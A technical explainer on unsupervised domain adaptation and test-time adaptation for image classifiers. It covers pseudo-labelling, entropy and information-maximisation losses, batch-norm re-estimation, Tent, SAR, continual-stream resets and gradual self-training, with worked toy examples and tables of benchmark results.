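By day, cars score between 1 and 3 on the brightness feature and buses between 5 and 7, with the cut-off at 4. Suppose dusk adds 1.5 to every score. Cars now lie between 2.5 and 4.5 and buses between 6.5 and 8.5. The old cut-off misclassifies the quarter of the cars above 4, so accuracy is 87.5% if the classes are equally common.

If we now keep only predictions whose scores are at least 1 away from the cut-off, the remaining "cars" score between 2.5 and 3, the remaining "buses" score between 6.5 and 8.5, and all of these labels are correct. For simplicity, we ignore the source images and put the new cut-off halfway between the two groups, at 4.75. This cut-off classifies every vehicle correctly.

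If the evening adds 2.5 instead, cars lie between 3.5 and 5.5 and buses between 7.5 and 9.5. The old cut-off of 4 classifies 62.5% correctly. No car is far enough below 4 to pass the threshold, while a quarter of the cars score above 5 and enter the training set as "buses". Every kept label is now "bus", so the retrained classifier outputs "bus" for everything and accuracy drops to 50%, even though 80% of the kept labels are correct.

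Removing the confidence threshold would not help in either case. The old cut-off already fits all of its own predictions perfectly, so retraining on them would leave it at 4. Self-training corrects errors when most of the wrong predictions have low confidence and each class keeps some confident, correct examples.

### Confidence without collapse

A related approach skips the pseudo-labels and trains the network to be more certain about target images by minimising the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p log p. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 for a 50/50 prediction and 0.33 for a 90/10 one (using natural logarithms). Minimising it pushes each prediction towards the class that is already most probable, much as a pseudo-label does. Tent, mentioned earlier, uses the same loss at test time.

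Entropy minimisation has an easy wrong solution, which is to call every picture a bus with complete certainty. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, therefore use information maximisation, which adds a diversity term:

loss = average entropy of the predictions − entropy of the average prediction

If the network predicts 50/50 for every picture, the loss is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. If it confidently calls every picture a bus, the loss is 0 − 0 = 0. If it confidently calls half the pictures cars and half buses, the loss is 0 − 0.69 = −0.69, the lowest possible. Their results in the table show how much the second term matters. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over classes for VisDA-2017.

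| Training on target images | Office31 | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (source-only) | 79.3 | 60.2 | 46.6 |
| Entropy | 83.5 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Entropy and diversity | 87.3 | 70.5 | 80.4 |
| Both, plus ordinary pseudo-labels | 87.5 | 70.3 | 82.9 |
| Both, plus pseudo-labels from class centres | 88.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 |

On Office-Home, which has 65 classes, minimizing entropy alone lowers accuracy by almost 5 points compared with no adaptation. With the diversity term added, accuracy is 10 points higher than with no adaptation.

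However, the diversity term favours equal class proportions, so under label shift, minimising the loss can make the classifier less accurate. If 90% of the target pictures show cars and the rest show buses, a perfect and fully confident classifier has a loss of −0.33, while an equally confident one that wrongly labels 40% of the pictures as buses has a lower loss of −0.69.

Minimum class confusion (MCC) avoids this particular problem. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum Class Confusion for Versatile Domain Adaptation*, noticed that a source-only model labelled more than 25% of the real cars in VisDA-2017 as trucks. Their loss penalises predictions that split their probability between two classes. It first divides all scores by a temperature, which makes overconfident predictions milder. With a temperature of 2.5, for instance, scores of 3 and 2 give 60% instead of 73%. Then, for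 each pair of classes j and k in a batch, it computes

C(j, k) = sum over images of w × p(j) × p(k)

where the weight w is larger for images with low entropy. Finally it divides each C(j, k) by the total for class j and averages over the classes the share that falls on other classes.

Suppose two pictures have equal weights, and one is predicted 80% car and 20% bus, the other 40% car and 60% bus. C(car, car) is 0.80, C(car, bus) is 0.40 and C(bus, bus) is 0.40. The shares of confusion are 0.40 ÷ 1.20 = 33% for cars and 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 50% for buses, and the loss is their average, 0.42. If every prediction is fully certain and both classes appear, the loss is 0, whether the split is 50/50 or 90/10. But if every picture gets the same prediction, say 99% car, the shares are 1% and 99% and the loss is 0.5. Dividing by class totals therefore penalises collapse onto one class without favouring equal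 proportions.

On VisDA-2017, Jin and colleagues report accuracies of 52.4% for the source-only model, 57.0% for entropy minimisation and 78.8% for MCC. A confident mistake adds almost nothing to the MCC loss, because one of the two probabilities in each product is close to zero. MCC therefore hardly reinforces such mistakes, but it does not correct them either.

Methods that do use pseudo-labels can limit the damage from wrong ones by changing the classification loss. Ordinary cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label. It pulls hardest on images whose label the network finds unlikely, and among pseudo-labels those are often the wrong ones. Generalised cross-entropy, a loss for noisy labels, replaces it with

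(1 − p^q) ÷ q

for some q between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0 this becomes −log p, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p. Its gradient is p^q times that of cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, a label to which the network gives 10% keeps only 20% of its usual pull, while one at 90% keeps 93%. The network also learns more slowly from labels that are surprising but correct, and the loss offers little protection against a wrong label that the network already believes.

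### When to renew the labels

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) recomputes the pseudo-labels in every batch. The network classifies a mildly altered copy of each unlabelled image, flipped or shifted by up to an eighth of its width. If its top probability is at least 95%, that class becomes the label for a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The distortion gives the network something to learn. If the network gives "bus" a probability of 97% on the mild copy and 40% on the distorted one, the loss is 0.92, whereas training on the mild copy again would give a loss of only 0.03. Few predictions pass the threshold early on, so training starts with the easy images without needing a schedule.

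FixMatch had an error of 5.1% on CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection of small photographs, when trained with 250 labelled images, against 49.8% for ordinary pseudo-labelling. The labelled and unlabelled images in that test came from the same distribution. FixMatch does much worse under domain shift. Liu, Wang and Long (2021), in *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, measured its accuracy on VisDA-2017 with a ResNet-50 at 64.9%, below CDAN's 70.0%.

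*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) introduced Noisy Student, which trains a teacher network to completion on labelled images before using it to label others. A student network of at least the same size then learns from the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together. The teacher labels clean images, while the student has to reproduce those labels from distorted images, with parts of its network randomly switched off. The student then becomes the next teacher. Xie and colleagues did this three times.

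They prefer a separate teacher because a network's early predictions are inaccurate and low-confidence, and training it to agree with them keeps its confidence low. In preliminary tests on ImageNet, methods without a separate teacher worked less well. However, a teacher's mistakes stay in place for a whole round, whereas FixMatch can drop a wrong label at the next batch, though it can pick up a new one just as quickly.

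Xie and colleagues started with 300 million unlabelled photographs, kept those that the model classified with confidence above 30%, and balanced the classes by capping large ones and duplicating images in small ones. Compared with training on ImageNet alone, adding these images raised the network's accuracy from 85.5% to 88.4% on ordinary images and from 49.6% to 83.7% on ImageNet-A, and lowered its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 47.5% to 30.0%. The experiment differs from adaptation to a target domain because the unlabelled images came from a broad collection rather than from the test sets. That collection may have included blurred or foggy pictures, as LAION does.

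### Checking pseudo-labels against the source

Liu and colleagues also examined why pseudo-labels fail under domain shift. When they resampled VisDA-2017 so that source and target had the same distribution, the pseudo-labels had almost the same class proportions as the true labels. Under covariate shift, four of the twelve classes hardly appeared among the pseudo-labels. Half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true class proportions stayed at about 0.26 throughout training, although the error rate kept falling. About 26% of the pseudo-labels would have to change class for the proportions to match, so at least that share must be wrong.

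Confidence also became a poorer predictor of whether a pseudo-label was correct. The probability that a correct pseudo-label had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.89 without shift to 0.78 with it.

Their remedy, cycle self-training (CST), uses the source labels to test the pseudo-labels. It puts two heads on a shared backbone and alternates two steps:

- Forward: the source head labels the target images.
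- Reverse: a target head learns from these pseudo-labels alone, and the backbone then changes so that both heads classify the source images correctly.

The reverse step penalises pseudo-labels when a head trained on them performs badly on the source. In a constructed example, many rules fit the source equally well, but only one works on the target, and each of the others gives every target image the same label. A head trained on those labels outputs one class everywhere and fails on the source, so CST rejects the rule, whereas ordinary self-training chooses among the rules at random.

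CST also replaces entropy with Tsallis entropy, (1 − Σ p^α) ÷ (α − 1), choosing α between 1 and 2 by how well the target head does on the source. This is ordinary entropy at α = 1 and 1 − Σ p² at α = 2. With two classes, the α = 2 version pushes about as hard as ordinary entropy on predictions near 50% but less than half as hard at 99%, so wrong predictions stay correctable for longer.

On VisDA-2017 with a ResNet-50, the reverse step alone reached 70.1%, compared with 64.9% for FixMatch. Adding the gentler Tsallis entropy to FixMatch gave 73.4%, and full CST reached 77.5%. The change of entropy thus contributed at least as much as the reverse step.

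The cycle can't detect every failure. In the earlier counterexample, the backbone aligns the two domains perfectly but swaps the classes. The source head's pseudo-labels then train an identical target head, which classifies every source image correctly even though it is wrong on every target image.

### Hiding parts of the image

Masked image consistency (*MIC*; Hoyer, Dai and colleagues, 2022) adds a harder prediction task to an existing adaptation method. It blanks out about 70% of the square patches in a target image and trains the network to predict the label that a teacher network gives to the unmasked image. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the trained network's weights. In classification, each step sets them to 0.9 times their old value plus 0.1 times the trained network's current weights. MIC multiplies the loss for each image by the teacher's confidence.

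MIC masks parts of target images, so the network has to learn which parts of an object go together, such as the wheels and windows of a bus. It raised accuracy on VisDA-2017 from 89.8% to 92.8% with a vision transformer, and on Office-Home from 84.3% to 86.2%. These gains are over a base method that already combined CDAN with MCC.

The masks are essential to MIC, at least in a related task where the network assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. In tests by Hoyer and colleagues, the network scored 68.3 without MIC, 70.6 with it, and 50.6 with everything in MIC except the masks. A network that learns to infer hidden regions also relies more on their surroundings. Results got worse for a few rare classes, and Hoyer and colleagues suspect that misleading context was the cause.

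### Adapting without the source images

CST and feature matching both need labelled source images. SHOT, the method Liang and colleagues used to get the information-maximisation results above, needs only the trained source model. It freezes the head and trains the backbone on target images until their features fit the head. This works because source training moves the features of each class towards that class's weight vector in the head, so the frozen weights still show roughly where the source classes were.

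Information maximisation moves target features towards these places, but can send them to the wrong one. If a picture of the second class gets probabilities of 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%, lowering its entropy pushes it to the first class. SHOT therefore takes its pseudo-labels from the target images' own clusters:

1. For each class, average the features of all target images, weighted by the probability of that class.
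2. Give each image the class whose average points in the most similar direction.
3. Recompute the averages from these labels and assign the classes once more.

The snowy car from the first toy classifier had features (1.5, 1), and the head classified it as a bus with a probability of 62%. If the average features are (2, 1) for snowy cars and (1, 2) for snowy buses, this car's cosine similarity is 0.99 to the car average and 0.87 to the bus average, so its pseudo-label becomes "car".

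SHOT reached 71.8% accuracy on Office-Home, slightly above the 70.0% that Liu and colleagues later reported for CST, which uses source images. On VisDA-2017, SHOT raised accuracy on trucks from 8.0% to 58.2% but lowered it on cars from 67.6% to 57.3%.

Without source images, a method cannot measure the distance between source and target features, reweight the source classes or run CST's reverse step. Training also has no true labels to counteract a drift towards wrong answers. *COSMO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how, under large shifts, the model's self-made labels inherit its source bias and progressively reinforce it. *COSMO* adds a vision-language model as a second source of guidance. SHOT also needs enough target images, and Liang and colleagues suggest this is why it trailed the best method on Office31's small domains.

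If the shift has a simple known form, it may be safer to adjust the images than to change the classifier. Sahoo, Shanmugam and Guttag (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data*, trained a small network to adjust each target image's rotation, brightness and contrast so that the source model becomes more confident. On darkened or low-contrast CIFAR-10 images, this beat retraining the whole classifier on fewer than 1,000 labelled target images. It did less well on overexposed images, where no adjustment can restore the lost colour.

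### When self-training provably helps

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that self-training can remove errors under three conditions. They call two images neighbours if small changes, such as shifts or distortions, can make them identical.

- Expansion: within a class, the neighbourhood of any small group of images is more than three times as large as the group.
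- Separation: small alterations change the true class of only a small share μ of images.
- Good initial labels: fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong in every class.

The classifier is trained to fit the pseudo-labels and to give an image and its altered copies the same class. Suppose 10% of the cars have the wrong pseudo-label and the expansion factor is 6. The neighbourhood of the mislabelled cars then covers at least 60% of all cars, so it includes correctly labelled cars that make up at least 50% of all cars. A classifier that gives neighbours the same class fits more of the pseudo-labels if it contradicts the wrong 10% than if it contradicts the correct 50%.

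In general, the new error is at most

2 ÷ (c − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2c ÷ (c − 1) × μ

where c is the expansion factor or, if smaller, 1 divided by the highest share of wrong labels in any class. With 10% wrong labels in each class, c = 6 and μ = 0.5%, the limit is 4% + 1.2% = 5.2%. At c = 3 the first factor is 1 and the guarantee of improvement disappears.

A large gap between domains breaks the third condition first. In SHOT's experiments on VisDA-2017, the source-only model had an error below a third on only three of the twelve classes, and it misclassified 94% of the knives. SHOT still improved greatly on that model, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Expansion and separation are also impossible to confirm without target labels. If snowy cars form a cluster next to snowy buses, enforcing consistency will spread wrong labels instead of correct ones.

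Wei and colleagues' theorem allows the class proportions to change, provided that the pseudo-labels stay good in every class. Liu and colleagues' guarantee for CST assumes that the source and target have the same class proportions. Practical methods often make a similar assumption when they balance their pseudo-labels. *Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2025), for example, selects the same number of confident images for each predicted class. This keeps common classes from crowding out rare ones, but it distorts the class proportions if, say, 90% of the target images are cars.

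### Confidence that does not match accuracy

A classifier is calibrated if, among predictions made with 95% confidence, 95% are correct. Keeping only predictions with at least 95% confidence would then give at most 5% wrong labels. Under domain shift, this limit is no longer guaranteed, and *ProCal* (2026) attributes many of the wrong pseudo-labels near class boundaries to the shift. It combines the original source model's probabilities with those of the current model and those predicted for similar target images, so that a single overconfident prediction has less influence.

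In *Label Calibration in Source Free Domain Adaptation*, Rai, Thakur and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to how networks convert scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so with two classes, scores of 1.5 and 2 give the higher-scoring class the same 62% probability as scores of 11.5 and 12. Rai and colleagues instead treat the outputs as amounts of evidence for each class, which distinguishes a close call based on plenty of evidence from one based on hardly any.

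Findings conflict on whether pseudo-labels should keep their probabilities. Xie and colleagues found that "soft" labels, such as 70% car and 30% bus, worked slightly better than "hard" ones for unlabelled images unlike the training set. But *DA-Cal* (2026) reports that training on soft labels alone severely reduced performance in pixel labelling. The paper argues that soft and hard labels should be equivalent for a perfectly calibrated network, so the drop must be a sign of miscalibration. That seems too strong, because the two kinds of training differ even when the network is calibrated. For a calibrated 70/30 prediction, the loss is 0.36 against the top class and 0.61 against the full probabilities.

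*Analysis of Pseudo-Labeling for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation* (2025) varied the share of correct pseudo-labels and the share of images that received one, in a harder setting where the target also contains unknown classes. One set of runs started with 10% of images labelled and 70% of those labels correct. Raising the correct share to 90% lifted the score from 41.2 to 67.7, while labelling 60% of the images lifted it only to 46.4. In a second set, better labels raised the score from 51.6 to 55.7 and more labels raised it to 58.3, so a strict threshold is not always better.

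## Adapting at test time

Most of the self-training methods above make several passes through a collection of target images, but at test time a classifier has to label each batch as it arrives. The adaptation method that needs the least computation replaces some numbers that the network stored while training on the source images, and requires no further training.

### Stored averages that no longer fit

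Most convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers. For each feature x, such a layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

output = γ × (x − μ) ÷ σ + β

During training, μ and σ come from the current batch. The network also keeps running averages of them for use at test time, so that its prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch. Later layers rely on their inputs having about the same mean and spread as in training.

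Suppose a feature has the value 12 for daytime cars and 8 for buses, which are equally common. The stored mean is 10 and the stored standard deviation is 2. With γ = 1 and β = 0, cars give +1 and buses −1, and later layers treat a positive value as evidence for a car. Fog halves every value, to 6 for cars and 4 for buses. With the stored statistics, the outputs are −2 and −3, so both vehicles look like buses. Over the foggy images, the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, which can be computed without labels. Normalizing with these values restores the outputs to +1 and −1.

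In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) applied this repair to ImageNet-C, one corruption and severity at a time. ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7% to 62.2%, and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 standard architectures they tried improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently reached 48.7% accuracy with ResNet-50, using about 32 images to estimate the statistics.

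With very few images the new estimates are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blend them with the stored ones:

μ = N ÷ (N + n) × stored mean + n ÷ (N + n) × new mean

Here n is the number of test images, and N sets how many images the stored mean counts for. They blend the variances in the same way. With N = 16, a single test image has a weight of only 1/17, yet adapting to it lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4%. Without blending, adaptation needed about eight images to beat the unadapted network.

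This adaptation barely reduced the mean corruption error of a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, from 51.7% to 51.6%. Those images, like LAION's, may already have included similar corruptions.

### Tent

Tent, by Wang and colleagues, re-estimates the statistics and also trains the scales γ and shifts β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Everything else stays fixed. For each batch, typically 64 images on ImageNet-C, it does the following:

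1. Compute μ and σ in every normalisation layer from this batch alone.
2. Predict a class for each image and return the predictions.
3. Compute the average entropy of the predictions and its gradient with respect to every γ and β.
4. Change each γ and β slightly to lower the entropy, and keep the new values for the next batch.

Each batch therefore benefits only from what Tent learned on earlier batches. On ImageNet-C, Tent had an average error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating the statistics alone.

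Updates can lower entropy without improving the answers. If "car" leads "bus" by 0.5 points, its probability is 62%. Doubling that lead raises the probability to 73% and lowers the entropy from 0.66 to 0.58, but the answer is still "car". Accuracy changes only when the updates alter the balance between features. Wang and colleagues found that Tent moved features closer to those of a network trained with target labels, so on corrupted images the updates do more than raise confidence.

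Tent needs a model that already predicts reasonably well on the target data. When a model trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) was tested on house numbers (SVHN), Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), which repeats the Tent experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, found that Tent's benefit grows sharply with the severity of the corruption. Severe corruption leaves more errors to correct, but on that ten-class task it apparently still leaves enough correct predictions to learn from.

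### Robust pseudo-labels

Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, replaced the entropy with pseudo-labels and the generalised cross-entropy loss described in the previous section. They updated the pseudo-labels after every training step and used all images, including those with uncertain predictions. Excluding images below a confidence threshold helped with ordinary cross-entropy, but with the generalised loss a threshold of 90% raised the mCE on their tuning corruptions from 49.7% to 51.8%.

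This robust pseudo-labelling lowered ResNet-50's mCE on the 15 test corruptions to 50.5%. Tent had reached 53.5%, but most of that difference came from tuning. When Rusak and colleagues tuned the learning rate and number of passes for entropy minimisation just as carefully, on ImageNet-C's four spare corruptions, it reached 51.6%. On small datasets such as CIFAR-10-C, entropy minimisation usually did better than robust pseudo-labelling. Robust pseudo-labelling also lowered the mCE of the Instagram-pretrained network to 40.9%, although re-estimating its statistics had not helped.

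Both losses made the network overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.3 to 10.6 percentage points, and from 2.9 to 18.7 at the highest severity. Both losses also made accuracy collapse after too many passes over the test images.

### One image at a time

Some methods adapt to each image separately, so the order of the images cannot affect the results. MEMO makes altered copies of the image, trains the network to give them the same confident answer, and then restores the original model. DDA uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make the image look more like a source image, and leaves the classifier unchanged.

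In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested MEMO and DDA on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. MEMO raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.0% to 23.9%, and DDA raised it to 27.3%. DDA's gain came mostly from images with noise corruptions. It raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 2.2% to 32.1% but lowered it under fog from 24.4% to 17.2%. Both methods were also much slower than Tent, which processed 50,000 images in 110 seconds on one GPU. MEMO took about 15.5 hours and DDA about 41 hours.

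### Batches that mislead

Re-estimation assumes that a batch is a fair sample of one target domain, and the foggy vehicles show three ways for this to fail.

- **One class per batch.** If every image shows a bus, every value is 4 and so is the mean. The layer outputs 0 for all of them, and the evidence for "bus" is gone.
- **Label shift.** If 90% of the vehicles are cars, the mean is 5.8 and the standard deviation 0.6. Cars now give only +0.33 instead of +1, so a slightly unusual car can end up on the wrong side of zero.
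- **Mixed conditions.** If half the images are foggy and half are clear, the mean is 7.5. A foggy car, at 6, then looks like a bus, and a clear bus, at 8, looks like a car.

Very small batches cause a similar problem, since the mean of each batch depends heavily on what its few images show. Niu and colleagues found that Tent's accuracy with batch normalisation dropped severely when batches had fewer than eight images. It also dropped as they made one class increasingly dominant at each moment of the stream, although the classes were balanced over the whole stream.

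They ran the same tests on networks that compute their statistics within each image. Group normalisation does this over groups of features, and layer normalisation, which transformers use, does it over all the features. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. SAR is Niu and colleagues' own method.

| Network | Method | One image per batch | Images in class order | 15 corruptions mixed |
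|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | Unadapted | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| | Tent | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | Unadapted | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| | Tent | 21.5% | 22.0% | 13.4% |
| | SAR | 34.5% | 37.2% | 38.3% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | Unadapted | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| | Tent | 47.7% | 47.3% | 16.5% |
| | SAR | 56.3% | 58.0% | 57.1% |

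Changing the normalisation removes the bad statistics, but Tent still fails in several of these tests. Niu and colleagues observed this on the group-normalised network under severe noise. The gradients suddenly grew, the network began to give every image the same class, and the gradients then shrank to almost nothing. By then the entropy was close to its minimum, so further updates did not correct the predictions.

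SAR adds three safeguards to Tent:

- It skips images whose entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum, because many of them produce large, unreliable gradients.
- Before each step, it finds the small change to the trained parameters that would raise the entropy most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the actual parameters. This favours settings where small changes matter little, so a bad batch does less damage.
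- It restores the original parameters when the running average of the entropy becomes suspiciously low, which is a sign of collapse.

With images in class order, skipping raised the transformer's accuracy from 47.6% to 53.1%, adding the modified gradient raised it to 54.5%, and restoring the parameters as well raised it to 58.2%. The last gain came entirely from snow and frost, where the network had collapsed despite the other two safeguards. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with penalties that keep the features themselves from collapsing.

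### Long streams and the case for starting again

Researchers at first tested most methods on one corruption at a time and reset the model in between, whereas a camera in use would meet one condition after another. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for this setting, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each stream has 7.5 million images with two corruptions each, one fading as the other grows. Press and colleagues adjusted the severities so that an unadapted ResNet-50 stays at about 34%, 17% or 2% accuracy throughout a stream. A drop in an adapted model's accuracy therefore can't come from harder images.

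Their own method, RDumb, restores the original model every 1,000 batches. Between resets it runs ETA, a variant of Tent that skips uncertain images and images whose predictions resemble earlier ones. The table compares RDumb with other methods on ResNet-50. EATA is ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. CoTTA learns from a moving-average teacher, as MIC does, and restores a random 0.1% of its weights at each step.

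| Method | 15 corruptions in turn (750,000 images) | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Robust pseudo-labels | 21.8% | 7.5% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
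| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA and ETA appear stable on the shorter stream but collapse on the longer ones. Re-estimating the statistics never collapses here because it carries nothing over between batches. EATA remained stable on ResNet-50, but on a vision transformer it scored 38.5% on the medium streams, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%.

Resets lose little accuracy because adaptation is fast. On the spare corruptions, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. The reset interval hardly matters, since resetting every 500 or every 2,000 batches gave accuracy within a point of the best result. On the hard streams, however, EATA beat RDumb on four of nine backbones, and on one of those four both methods did worse than no adaptation.

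Later work tries not to discard everything the model has learned. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) chooses when to reset and which parts of the network to restore. With a very small transformer on the medium CCC streams, ETA alone scored 34.2%, periodic resets lowered this to 32.5%, and selective resets raised it to 36.5%.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, trace the collapse of methods like CoTTA to the updating of the teacher. At each step the teacher keeps 99.9% of its old weights and takes 0.1% from the student. After 5,000 steps, the original model's direct share of the teacher is 0.999^5000, or 0.7%, and the rest comes from students that learned partly from wrong labels. With CoTTA's loss alone, accuracy was 27.3% on one pass through the ImageNet-C sequence but 7.9%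 over 20 passes. With a teacher that was never updated, it was 28.8% on one pass and 31.3% over 20. With the full CoTTA method, a teacher that kept 99.99% of its weights at each step did better than the fixed teacher over 20 passes but much worse over 100. A test of any fixed length can therefore miss a collapse that comes later.

### Transformers and the results of 2025 and 2026

Layer normalisation stores no averages from training, so a transformer has no outdated statistics to replace, but corruption can still harm its performance. Schneider and colleagues found that a group-normalised ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 72.4%. This was better than the batch-normalised version without adaptation (76.7%), but much worse than the batch-normalised version with new statistics (62.2%). They suggest that the shift is still there, but is harder to correct because the other weights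 have absorbed it.

Test-time training can change a transformer's scales and shifts, but training more of its weights may work better. Rusak and colleagues adapted a small vision transformer with the self-supervised loss from its pretraining. Its mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 62.3% to 51.8% when they trained only small affine layers, and to 43.5% when they trained all the weights. For ResNet-50 with robust pseudo-labels, however, training all the weights worked less well than training only the scales and shifts.

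Much recent work avoids backpropagation, which needs extra memory and a network whose gradients are available. *NEO* (2025) re-centres a transformer's features without optimisation. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) freezes the whole network, keeps running statistics of the target features, and adjusts how far it corrects the prediction for each image. *ZOTTA* (2026) does train, but uses only forward passes to estimate which changes help. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, it reached 44.9% with a group-normalised ResNet-50, ahead of Tent and CoTTA and slightly behind SAR and EATA, which use backpropagation.

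Methods that use gradients have also improved. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) lists published ImageNet-C errors of 55.8% without adaptation, 51.0% for Tent and 43.4% for the continual method ViDA, and reproduces all three to within about half a point. Zeng and colleagues report that Tent gains less than a point on the vision-language model CLIP.

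There is no single current record accuracy because papers start from different models. At the highest severity, the unadapted base-size vision transformer scores 29.9% in Niu and colleagues' tests and 40.1% in Press and colleagues' tests. A method's gain over its own starting point is therefore more informative than its final accuracy.

### Why corruptions are easier to undo

Re-estimating the statistics works when a shift moves the features of all images in the same way. Schneider and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling ImageNet-C so that each batch mixed corruptions and severities. The images were as corrupted as before, but the gain in accuracy shrank from 11.5 points to 0.2.

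Changes of pose and shape are more like the shuffled version. A car's wheels are hidden from above and its side windows are hidden from the front, so there is no common change to subtract. On ObjectNet, whose photographs vary in rotation, viewpoint and background, new statistics lowered ResNet-50's error only from 78.2% to 76.0%. The unadapted group-normalised network did better, at 70.8%. On ImageNet-A, the error stayed above 99%. Schneider and colleagues conclude that corrupted images still contain the features the network relies on, but that the network has learned the wrong features for these test sets, which rescaling can't fix.

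Style falls in between, because a drawing style can shift many images in the same way but may also remove the texture and detail that the network uses. Rusak and colleagues adapted ResNet-50 to six DomainNet styles, using the classes that overlap with ImageNet.

| Style | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 40.1% | 37.3% |
| Paintings | 65.1% | 57.8% |
| Clip art | 76.0% | 63.6% |
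| Sketches | 82.0% | 73.0% |
| Infographics | 89.6% | 85.1% |
| Quick drawings | 99.2% | 99.8% |

Results improved considerably on clip art and sketches, but almost every pseudo-label for quick drawings was wrong from the start. A much larger network's error on infographics rose from 77.9% to 94.3%. Rusak and colleagues found a similar split on real data from WILDS. Adaptation helped to detect tumours on slides from a new hospital, where the images share one shift, but it failed on satellite images that mix many regions.

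## Intermediate domains between source and target

Self-training on quick drawings failed because almost every pseudo-label was wrong from the start. If images are available from conditions between the source and the target, a classifier can adapt to a large shift in several steps, each small enough for most of its pseudo-labels to be right.

Rotated handwritten digits are the usual example. A network trained on upright digits recognises only about a third of digits turned by nearly 60 degrees. But a turn of 5 degrees hardly changes a digit, so the network still labels most slightly turned digits correctly. After training on its own labels for these, it can label digits turned a little further, and so on up to 60 degrees.

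The earlier example of vehicles at dusk shows why this works. Self-training from a cut-off of 4 failed when every brightness score rose by 2.5 in the evening. Suppose we also have unlabelled photographs from earlier that evening, when the scores had risen by only 1.25.

1. Cars now score between 2.25 and 4.25 and buses between 6.25 and 8.25. The predictions at least 1 away from the cut-off are cars between 2.25 and 3 and all the buses, and they are all correct. The new cut-off, halfway between these groups, is about 4.6.
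2. After another 1.25, cars score between 3.5 and 5.5 and buses between 7.5 and 9.5. The confident predictions are a few cars just above 3.5 and all the buses, again all correct. The cut-off moves to about 5.6 and classifies every vehicle correctly.

The total shift is 2.5, the same shift that reduced accuracy to 50% in one step. The second step barely works, because only about 6% of the cars pass the threshold.

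### Gradual self-training

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proposed this procedure under the name gradual self-training:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source images.
2. Pseudo-label the images of the nearest intermediate domain, and discard the 10% with the least confident predictions.
3. Train the classifier on the remaining pseudo-labelled images.
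4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each further domain in order, ending with the target.

They tested it on two image collections. The first is MNIST digits, with the source rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, the target by 55 to 60 degrees and the intermediate images by angles in between. Each digit image appears at only one angle, so the network can't track the same image across rotations. The second, Portraits, contains American high-school yearbook photographs labelled by gender. The source is 2,000 photographs from 1905 to 1935, the target is 2,000 from 1969 to 1973, and the intermediate set is 14,000 from the years between. In both cases, a small convolutional network was 97–98% accurate on new source images.

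| Training | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

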